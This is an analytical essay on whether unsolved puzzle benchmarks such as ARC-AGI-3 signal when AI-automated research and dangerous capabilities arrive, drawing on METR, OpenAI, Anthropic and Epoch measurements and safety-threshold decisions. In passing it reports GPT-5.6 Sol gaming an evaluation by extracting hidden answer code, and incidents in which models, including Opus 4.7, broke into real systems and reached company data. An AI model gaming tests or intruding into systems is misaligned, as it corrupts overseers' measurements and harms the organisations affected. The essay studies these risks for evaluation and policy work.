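An AI can copy itself mostly by following existing manuals, although it may need to recover from surprises more quickly than it would in research. AI research seems to depend most on new ideas, because it aims to discover things that no manual contains. A weakness at abstract reasoning about novel puzzles should therefore hold AI back most in research. If AI can greatly speed up research despite that weakness, unsolved puzzle tests are a poor guide to when the danger from automated research will arrive.

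### Four kinds of work

The work of an AI research team falls roughly into four kinds, which differ in how easily anyone can check the results.

| Kind of work | Example | How easily can someone check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Writing the code that trains a model | Easily, because the code passes its tests or fails them |
| Running experiments | Watching a training run for faults | Fairly easily, because most faults show up in the records |
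| Choosing experiments | Deciding which of ten ideas to test, and what the result means | Only by paying for the experiment |
| Inventing methods | Thinking of a new way to train models | Slowly, because what helps a small model may not help a large one |

If ARC Prize is right about the importance of exact feedback, automation should begin at the top of this table and move down.

### Longer tasks with clear answers

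METR's time horizons are the best-known measurement of the first two kinds of work. METR times skilled people on each task, then fits an S-shaped curve relating a model's chance of success to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that models' time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. If horizons keep doubling at that pace, they would reach about 160 hours, a month of full-time work, in roughly nine more months.

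A 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do half of everything a researcher does in 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people METR times start with little knowledge of the project, like a new hire, so an experienced employee might need much less time. A model's success rate also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

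METR's trend in time horizons is more reliable than the lengths of the horizons in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the calculation to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

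Cheating can distort the figure even more. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the test, in one case by extracting hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR estimated Sol's horizon at about 11 hours if it counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates reliable, but concluded from other evidence that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

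Most of these tasks are self-contained, and a program can mark them. METR has also begun to test judgement by asking models to design new AI evaluations, which its staff assess. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. However, newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. The models' judgement also seems to be improving, but from a lower starting point.

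### Measurements inside OpenAI

OpenAI measures how well its agents do the work its researchers give them. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), it estimated that in October the agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

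OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents. The figures understate the agents' improvement if researchers now trust them with harder tasks, and overstate it if researchers have learned to pick tasks that suit the agents.

Success also depended on the kind of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Work on both kinds of task is fairly easy to check, so feedback alone doesn't explain where AI does well. The code for running models usually has to run fast inside a large existing system, which may be why it is harder to write.

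Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports the company's estimate that its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. In a survey, the median OpenAI researcher would rather lose 40% of their team's staff than lose the agents. For a team of ten, this values the agents at about four people, or two-thirds of what the remaining six contribute. By this measure, the agents contribute a lot but are far from replacing the team.

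Surveys that ask people how much AI speeds up their work are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on one in an earlier risk report, partly because people find this hard to estimate. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measurements of activity, because research has many possible bottlenecks. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), it says people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

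### The pace of progress at Anthropic and Google

METR tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

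The public evidence that Anthropic is improving its models faster comes mainly from the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

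METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress has gone from one unit a year to two, it would be about 1.2 units a year without AI. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

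Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. The internal models make it harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, though Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could support that view. The result also surprised people who follow the subject closely, such as the well-known forecaster Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

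In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up at its own laboratory, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The laboratory credited Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. But The News International reported in late November that the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

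The two statements can both be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company might need more and more help from AI to keep its index rising at the old rate. AI would then be a major factor in the gains even though the index was not rising any faster. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer or broader evidence than the October report.

### Choosing experiments

An AI that chooses experiments well saves a company computing power, one of the main limits on research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measures this skill separately from programming. The model being tested describes an experiment, a second AI writes the code and runs it, and the first model reads the results and decides what to try next. The second AI is the same in every trial, so a model gains no advantage from being better at programming.

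There are eight tasks, covering work such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same programming AI and had no other AI help. The best expert attempt on each task became the standard. The main score is:

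**Compute multiplier = expert's chip hours ÷ model's chip hours, to reach the same result**

A model has a multiplier of 2 if it needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per attempt on average, while the experts cost $9,123. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that.

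The quality of the final results shows no such acceleration and has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Recent models mainly reach good results sooner, which saves computing power but does not mean they find much better answers when they use all the computing power available.

TasteVal resembles ARC-AGI-3 more than any other measurement of research does. Both give the AI a problem, make it learn by acting, and compare its efficiency with that of a skilled or typical person. AI improved quickly on both during 2026, as one would expect if they test a shared skill, or if better training raises scores on all tests. But in TasteVal the AI already knows a lot about the subject and sees a score after each experiment, whereas a player of ARC-AGI-3 starts without knowing the goal.

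When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts always had a score to work with, so 0.54 probably understates how the model compares with people. But real research seldom comes with a reliable score, so a drop this large would be a serious weakness.

Models also made mistakes that good researchers avoid. The strongest experts first repeated the same experiment to measure how much its results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

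To check whether models had invented anything, the study also had an AI judge sort 540 of their final submissions into four classes. "Tuned" submissions adjusted a known recipe, "Composed" ones combined known parts, "Modified" ones changed a part substantially, and "Invented" ones contained a part found nowhere in the literature. None of the submissions was Invented, and neither was any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts.

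The human experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20% were Tuned, 72% were Composed and 8% were Modified. Opus 5.5 therefore overtook experts at research that the experts did without invention. The tasks may be too short for invention to help, since 40 hours on one chip is very little by a leading company's standards.

### Inventing a method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests invention more directly, by measuring whether an AI can discover a new training technique as good as one that people recently published and that the AI has never seen. The first published technique used for comparison, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempts by recent models achieved only 15% of that technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.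 It concludes that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D but will claim that it can.

That answer rests on a single technique, and the comparison is demanding because the paper about the technique was written after it had worked. Most new ideas in machine learning fail, so a good researcher with the same budget and problem might well fall short too. The 15% shows how far the models were from one successful idea, and they may have been closer to a typical researcher's result.

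A team led by the Princeton computer scientist Sayash Kapoor tested a system built on Claude Opus 4.8 on whole research projects. The team gave it the questions behind two papers submitted to a leading AI conference, with six days and $3,000 of computing for each. The researchers who wrote those papers scored its work 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, according to a *Nature* article republished as Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026).

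The system did the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments in a few days without getting stuck on errors, and it caught some of its own false statements. But its research judgement was poor. It committed to a hypothesis too early, did not go back when a method failed, and narrowed its conclusions until they meant very little. It also left much of its time and computing power unused.

These failures closely resemble how Opus 4.7 played ARC-AGI-3, where it settled on a theory and kept building on it after the evidence contradicted it. This resemblance is the best sign so far that puzzles and research depend on a shared ability. But it comes from only two projects, and the graders may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some experts also thought a stricter harness would have prevented some of the failures.

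Other tests of open-ended work give mixed results. Sina's *代码榜刷满分，AI科研却撞墙？* (2026) describes MLS-Bench, whose 140 research tasks in 12 fields require a better method instead of a higher score. AI also did poorly on it. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of Epoch AI's ordinary work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. AI had failed every task in an earlier attempt by an Epoch AI researcher in February.

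### Why the measurements disagree

AI can be twice as efficient as experts on TasteVal yet score only 15% on InnovationEval because the two tests cover different work. TasteVal supplies the problem and, in its main version, a score to improve. InnovationEval requires an idea that helps more than any amount of adjustment could. METR's time horizons and OpenAI's success rates mostly cover engineering, where the answers are clearest.

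Differences in the kind of work measured explain less of the gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind, since both measured the overall pace of progress. The two companies may differ in how much of their research AI does. Their indices also differ, and METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much the estimate depends on the analysis. If the true figure for Anthropic were near the bottom of that range, there would be almost no gap between the two companies.

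Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. A faster-rising index therefore does not prove that all abilities are improving faster. A company's models could improve twice as fast on tests in these two fields while their research judgement improved no faster than before.

### Many small gains or a few new ideas

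How dangerous it is to automate AI research depends on what makes AI better. On one view, progress is the sum of many small improvements, such as cleaner data, faster code and better settings, so an AI that is good at engineering can speed it up a great deal without inventing anything. On the other view, small improvements soon run out, and further progress requires new ideas.

The difference matters because whatever AI does not speed up ends up taking most of the time. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, uses this reasoning to explain why a company can write far more code without doing research much faster. If half of a researcher's work is not coding, and a project needs both halves, then even instant coding can only double the number of projects. Other people at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. The same arithmetic works for all four kinds of work:

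**Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (the sum, over each kind of work, of its share of the time ÷ its speed-up)**

The table compares the two views, with invented numbers.

| Kind of work | Speed-up from AI | Share of time if small gains dominate | Share of time if new ideas dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 10 times | 50% | 20% |
| Running experiments | 10 times | 20% | 15% |
| Choosing experiments | 2 times | 25% | 15% |
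| Inventing methods | None | 5% | 50% |
| **Overall speed-up** | | **4.1 times** | **1.6 times** |

If AI did the first three kinds of work instantly, the overall speed-up would be 20 times on the first view and 2 times on the second. METR's estimate for Anthropic, about twice the earlier pace, is therefore compatible with either view. A speed-up of three or four times lasting years would be hard to reconcile with the second view.

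The arithmetic assumes that one kind of work can't replace another, but in practice it sometimes can. A company with cheap engineering and well-chosen experiments could spend less time waiting for a brilliant idea by testing a hundred mediocre ones. Chollet's objection that new bottlenecks appear as old ones disappear suggests the gain would be smaller, and the supply of chips is an obvious candidate for the next bottleneck.

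TasteVal offers some support for the small-gains view, because both the experts and the best models got their results by combining known parts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the model's probability of a runaway loop driven only by better choice of experiments rose from 51% to 88%. They call this calculation naive because it assumes that a trend from small, quickly scored tasks holds for full-scale research. They also warn that progress may slow if it begins to require new ideas.

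The history of ARC-AGI-1 seems to support the other view. Years of building larger models barely raised the score, but it jumped within months once OpenAI trained models to reason at length. Refining the older method probably would not have produced that jump.

Even this change is hard to classify. Researchers already knew how to train a model by rewarding correct answers, and that models do better when they write out their reasoning. Combining the two might count as Composed under TasteVal's labels. If such combinations can be that valuable, AI may need less originality than the phrase "new idea" suggests, though it would still need to judge which combination deserves a large budget.

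People can also supply ideas that AI lacks. METR criticized Anthropic's earlier risk report for overlooking that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. If a company's staff thought of the methods and AI did everything else, research could move too fast for safety work and law to keep up. On the second view, research could speed up only so far until AI could invent methods itself, because the staff would not have ideas any faster than before.

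### What mathematics adds

Two mathematical results from 2026 show that AI can have new ideas. In May, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture about the unit distance problem, according to OpenAI's *Milestone*. The problem asks how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a flat surface. The mathematician Paul Erdős had conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than a suitably chosen grid. To disprove this, the model had to find arrangements that specialists had missed for decades. The later proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, is further evidence against the view that AI only repeats what it has read.

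This weakens one explanation of the InnovationEval result, that current models are incapable of originality. It fits better with the explanation that they are most original where they can easily check their ideas. A mathematician's AI can try thousands of arguments and discard the ones with errors, using only some computing time. An AI looking for a better training method has to run an experiment for each idea, and the result may be partly luck. Mathematicians also usually state the problem precisely before the AI begins, whereas machine-learning researchers often have to decide what the problem is.

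The AI systems may have produced the mathematical results by combining known techniques with unusual persistence. Sorting the year's AI proofs into classes like TasteVal's would help settle this, but nobody seems to have done so. Much human mathematics also combines known techniques, though, and a proof of that kind still counts as a discovery. Whether a better training method came from inspiration or from a very thorough search would also make no difference to the threat.

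GPT-5.6 Sol solved an open problem in mathematics despite its low official score on ARC-AGI-3, so a low score on that test is not enough to show that a model cannot invent training methods.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

A company could find out how much its progress depends on new ideas by listing the changes that improved its models over a year. For each change, it would record the size of the gain, whether the change was Tuned, Composed, Modified or Invented, and whether a person or an AI proposed it. Acceleration would need little invention if hundreds of small changes accounted for most of the gain, but much more if three or four new methods did. Anthropic's redactions suggest that companies would be reluctant to publish such a list, but an outside evaluator with access could publish the totals.

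Public tracking of how far AI research has been automated would also help. Ho (2026), in "Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D", proposes a new method modelled on O\*NET, the US government's database of the tasks that make up each occupation. If such a record showed AI taking over engineering and experiments while the overall pace of progress stayed level, the bottleneck would have to be something other than those tasks.

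Epoch AI could also extend InnovationEval by giving some of the models the central idea of the published technique in one sentence. These models would still have to work out the details and test them, while the others would get only the problem, as now. If the models given the idea achieved nearly all of the gains, invention would be the missing skill. If they also stopped near 15%, their weakness would be in carrying out and judging the research.

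## Which came first, the dangerous ability or the solved test

If a catastrophe requires skill at unfamiliar puzzles, AI systems should have solved the puzzle tests before they became dangerous. AI companies' safety decisions are a rough check on that order. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have several times given a model stronger safeguards, or kept it from the public, because they thought it might be dangerous or could not rule that out. Most of these decisions concern a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards.

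### Six decisions and the scores at the time

If a score in the table belongs to a different model, the model's name follows in brackets. "Missing" marks a gap in the comparison, not a score of zero.

| Date | Decision | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against weapons misuse | Single digits (public reasoning systems, March) | Not yet released | 21% (best model in Zhang and colleagues' study) |
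| July 2025 | OpenAI rates ChatGPT agent "High" for biology | Between single digits (March) and 37.6% (Opus 4.5, by December) | Not yet released | 21% (same study) |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability | Between 54% (Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's system, 2025) and 90.4% (Opus 5, July) | 0.50% (Opus 4.6) | 56.8%, or 64.7% with tools |
| June 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards | Missing | Missing; 1.5% (Opus 4.8) | Missing |
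| September 2026 | Anthropic judges that Claude Mythos 5.1 could help someone make a known weapon | 90.4% (Opus 5) | 30.2% (Opus 5) | Missing |
| November 2026 | Anthropic says it has met its research-acceleration threshold | 90.4% (Opus 5) | 97.7% (Claude Fable 5.2) | Missing |

Anthropic says the safeguards for Opus 4 included more than 100 security controls to make the model's weights harder to steal, and filters that block help with weapons. Two months later, Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a user's behalf, was the first product OpenAI had rated "High" for biological risk. OpenAI later gave GPT-5 the same rating. The exam score in these two rows is only a rough guide, and an agent with web access would probably have scored higher, as Opus 4.6 later did with tools.

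Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card, its report on a model's abilities and risks, without making the model generally available. This comes from hugobowne's notes on the card, *Claude Mythos Preview*. The exam scores come from another page of those notes, *Humanity's Last Exam*. No verified ARC-AGI-3 score for the model seems to be public.

Fable 5 has a similar gap. ARC Prize did not run verified tests of it in June because of data retention terms, though the title of The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, from July, suggests that someone scored it later. Opus 4.8 had the highest verified score in early June, 1.5%, according to ARC Prize results relayed in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (szatkus, 2026). But Anthropic had said a few days earlier that Opus 4.8 did not exceed Mythos Preview in capability,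 so the leader on the puzzles was not its developer's most capable model. A test can remain unsolved just because the strongest models have not taken it.

Five of the six decisions came before ARC Prize reported that any model had nearly solved ARC-AGI-3, and two of those came before the test existed. The other decision was OpenAI's "Critical" rating for hacking, which went to GPT-6 Astra, the same model that almost fully solved ARC-AGI-3. The order is reversed for ARC-AGI-1, on which o3 had already reached 87.5% in December 2024.

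### What counts as evidence for a threshold

The threshold definitions in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, concern what people could do with a model, or what the model could do in their place. Neither ARC-AGI nor HLE appears in any of them.

| Threshold | What it would take to cross it |
|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon that could be catastrophic |
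| New chemical or biological weapons | The model replaces the rare specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Sabotage | An organisation relies on the model so heavily, and gives it so much access, that it could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | The model replaces all of a company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress reaches double its normal pace because of automation |

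The list has no threshold for hacking, so the restriction of Mythos Preview seems to have been a separate judgement.

Anthropic defines doubling the pace of progress as fitting two normal years into one. Suppose computing power and the efficiency with which developers use it each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, the gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. Anthropic says this differs from doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double its results. To count, the pace must be at least double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

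No single score could settle whether a model has crossed one of these lines, and Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations it will use to decide. Instead, it asks for a strong argument that draws on many kinds of evidence. For example, when METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research task and a contest to train a small language model quickly. Puzzle and exam scores may be among the 212 and may also feed into a general index of capability, but their influence on the decision would then be small and indirect.

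Trials with specialists give more direct evidence. In one, experts used Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology and chemistry projects. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Opus 5.5. Yet no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for new weapons. The underlying model scores 97.7% on ARC-AGI-3, so a model can be nearly perfect at the puzzles without having the dangerous ability.

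Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed with that decision but not with how Anthropic makes such decisions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the assessments "a function of vibes" and asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. He doubted that the method would catch a sudden advance beforehand. His criticism affects the dates in the table, which record when a company became worried enough to act. The ability itself could have appeared earlier or later.

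### Decisions taken as a precaution

The 2025 decisions are weak evidence of danger because both companies said they were being cautious. Anthropic's May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* let a model keep the ordinary safeguards only if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds. Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the stronger safeguards, and said it might remove them if further tests were reassuring. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

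Later evidence suggests they may have acted early. Novices in the Active Site trial gained no large benefit from models of that period. Someone who believes puzzle skill is necessary could think both decisions were sensible and still say the danger had not arrived.

The hacking evidence is harder to explain this way. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on AISI's simulated company network, so the case for restricting it rested on a demonstrated ability as well as on risks nobody could rule out. AISI's independence from Anthropic also matters because a company gains publicity by describing its product as too powerful to release.

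By 1 September 2026, Anthropic was no longer acting only as a precaution in biology. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 states, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological weapon. The highest verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was then 30.2%, but ARC Prize published Astra's results two days later, and OpenAI must already have had the model on 1 September. The September row therefore shows the ability and the solved test arriving at about the same time.

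The research threshold gives the least support to the claim that danger came first. ARC-AGI-3 had been nearly solved for two months when Anthropic said it had met that threshold, and the company cited expected progress, not observations of current models. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. However, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated from Anthropic's private August report that progress had reached 1.97 times its earlier pace. METR thought the company might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, when the best official ARC-AGI-3 score was still far below Astra's, but most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking it had not.

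### The version that AI had nearly solved

Someone could also object that ARC-AGI-3 is the wrong version to compare with. By April 2026 the best systems had scored above 54% on ARC-AGI-2, and they would reach 90% a few months later. On this view, AI already had much of the skill when Mythos Preview appeared, and ARC-AGI-3 measured only what it still lacked.

A model could need the level of puzzle skill that ARC-AGI-2 tests in order to hack, and still fail every game in ARC-AGI-3. Neither the dates nor the correlations between test scores can rule this out, so the dates do not prove that hacking requires no abstraction.

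But it does not help anyone who wants to use the newest test as a sign of safety. They would have needed to know in advance that ARC-AGI-2 was the relevant version and what score on it indicated danger. In May 2025, by the same reasoning, the relevant version would have been ARC-AGI-1, which o3 had nearly solved while ARC-AGI-2 scores were in single digits. One can always find an earlier version that AI had mostly solved by the time of a given decision, but only in hindsight.

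The release dates also weaken the comparison. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, and ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March. ARC Prize builds each version around what current AI cannot do, so any dangerous ability that AI had in March 2026 was bound to come before a solution to ARC-AGI-3, whether or not that ability had anything to do with puzzles. The order of events is therefore weak evidence about which skills hacking needs, and the existence of an unsolved test is almost no evidence about how dangerous AI is.

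In September 2025, when Anthropic caught hackers using Claude Code to break into organisations, the best commercial models were still far from solving ARC-AGI-2. People directed that campaign, so it is evidence about hacking with human help, not attacks by AI alone.

### Scores that the harness held down

The models may have been more skilled than their low ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest. Changing two settings that affect a model's memory nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. If Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could have played the games well under better conditions, neither is an example of a dangerous model that was bad at puzzles.

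Some evidence suggests that better conditions alone would not have enabled AI to solve ARC-AGI-3 in the spring of 2026. ARC Prize gave the agent OpenClaw a memory and the ability to run code, and on 15 May it scored 5.2%, according to *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*. That is about ten times the best official score at launch but still very low. The same leaderboard lists an April score of 95.3% for a harness into which ARC Prize had built as much human intelligence as it could, so AI could play the games by then if people supplied the understanding.

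OpenClaw's score is not conclusive, because better memory features might have produced a higher one and nobody appears to have published a comparable run with Mythos Preview. The best single comparison is still GPT-5.5, which completed AISI's simulated network despite scoring 0.43% on the official test. GPT-5.5's true skill at the games may have been several times higher than that score suggests, but OpenClaw's result makes it unlikely that GPT-5.5 was close to Astra's level.

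If the harness objection is right and the official scores badly understated what models could do, anyone reassured by those scores in April 2026 was relying on a faulty measurement. People can use the objection to defend the idea that hacking needs puzzle skill, but then they can't also treat the published score as a safety signal.

### Restricted access and actual catastrophe

None of the four threats has yet produced a catastrophe, so the dates of the decisions in the table may show only that companies became nervous. Real danger may still require whatever skill the next unsolved test measures.

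In May 2026, Anthropic described catastrophic risks from releasing Opus 4.8 as low "given our current mitigations". In September, it raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned AI from very low to low, citing its uncertainty after the incidents in which models broke into real systems.

A company can judge a release safe because the model lacks the ability to do serious harm, or because safeguards stop people from using an ability that it has. An unsolved test is relevant only to the first reason, and Anthropic's later releases rely heavily on the second. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and hacking, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. If skill at hacking were harmless until AI could do something more original, the company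 would have little reason to keep two versions.

The absence of a catastrophe is hard to interpret for the same reason. AI may still lack a necessary skill, the safeguards may work, few people may have tried, or the attempts may have failed for ordinary reasons such as a lack of laboratory experience. The table doesn't show which explanation is correct. It supports the narrower claim that AI can gain abilities serious enough for developers to restrict while a well-known test of general intelligence is almost entirely unsolved. It doesn't show that AI could cause a catastrophe without the skills in that test.

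### What people concluded from failed tests

Hardly anyone seems to have argued explicitly that a failing ARC-AGI or HLE score means catastrophe is distant. The reassurance usually comes as a claim about AGI. When models failed ARC-AGI-3 at its launch in March 2026, Particle News wrote that people were already treating the result as a "reality check on sweeping AGI claims". In July, The Algorithmic Bridge similarly wrote that there is no AGI until AI saturates every version of ARC-AGI. Such remarks are reassuring about biological weapons or hacking only if nothing short of AGI could be dangerous, which neither publication claimed.

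ARC Prize came closest to a general argument from failure. On 1 May 2026, it wrote that when AI agents meet unfamiliar tools and websites at work, "failure will often look exactly like the failure modes in ARC-AGI-3". This was a prediction about reliability, which the foundation did not present as a reason to relax about safety. The break-in by Opus 4.7 is evidence against an inference readers could easily draw from it, that an AI which gets stuck on a website would also get stuck during an attack. The model misunderstood its situation and still reached a real company's data.

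Chollet has treated scores on his tests as evidence about how far off AGI is. After Astra's result, he said that progress had been twice as fast as he had predicted and brought his AGI forecast forward, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). That was a reasonable response to new evidence, but it also shows that using such a forecast to decide when to build safeguards is risky, because it can move by years in a single week.

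On 3 September 2026, the day ARC Prize published Astra's scores, Gary Marcus denied that they proved AGI but wrote of Astra's possible risks, "I doubt the world is ready." Someone can therefore be sceptical about how general a model's intelligence is without thinking the model is safe.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 supports that separation. Written by an international group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in February, it describes AI performance as "jagged". It also notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Both observations concern the same generation of models. If abilities are that uneven, a model's failure at an easy task is poor evidence that it will fail at a dangerous one.

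### How much warning a solved test would give

Even if a catastrophe requires puzzle skill, governments and companies have to decide when to start preparing for it. The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 1.5% on 1 June 2026 to 62.7% on 3 September, under the same kind of minimal setup. Any that had waited for the first clear sign of progress would have had about three months to design and test safeguards and secure their model weights.

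Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Opus 4 before they were clearly necessary, and said one reason was to have time to find out how well they worked. It had expected since its previous model that it might soon need them. The drawback was that its filters sometimes blocked harmless questions.

Anthropic's research threshold shows the difficulty of waiting for proof. In a financial filing on 26 October 2026, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold on the basis of expected progress. Zinner explains that expectations have to count because test scores come from finished models, so by the time the scores show a faster trend, the research behind it is over. Scores on ARC-AGI and HLE have the same delay.

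A decision based on a forecast is much harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. The material it did not allow METR to publish also included forecasts for future models. Crossing the research threshold has less strict consequences than crossing the weapons thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which describes the February 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic commits to keep its stronger safeguards at the chemical and biological thresholds whatever its competitors do, while at the research threshold it commits to pursue a set of published safety goals.
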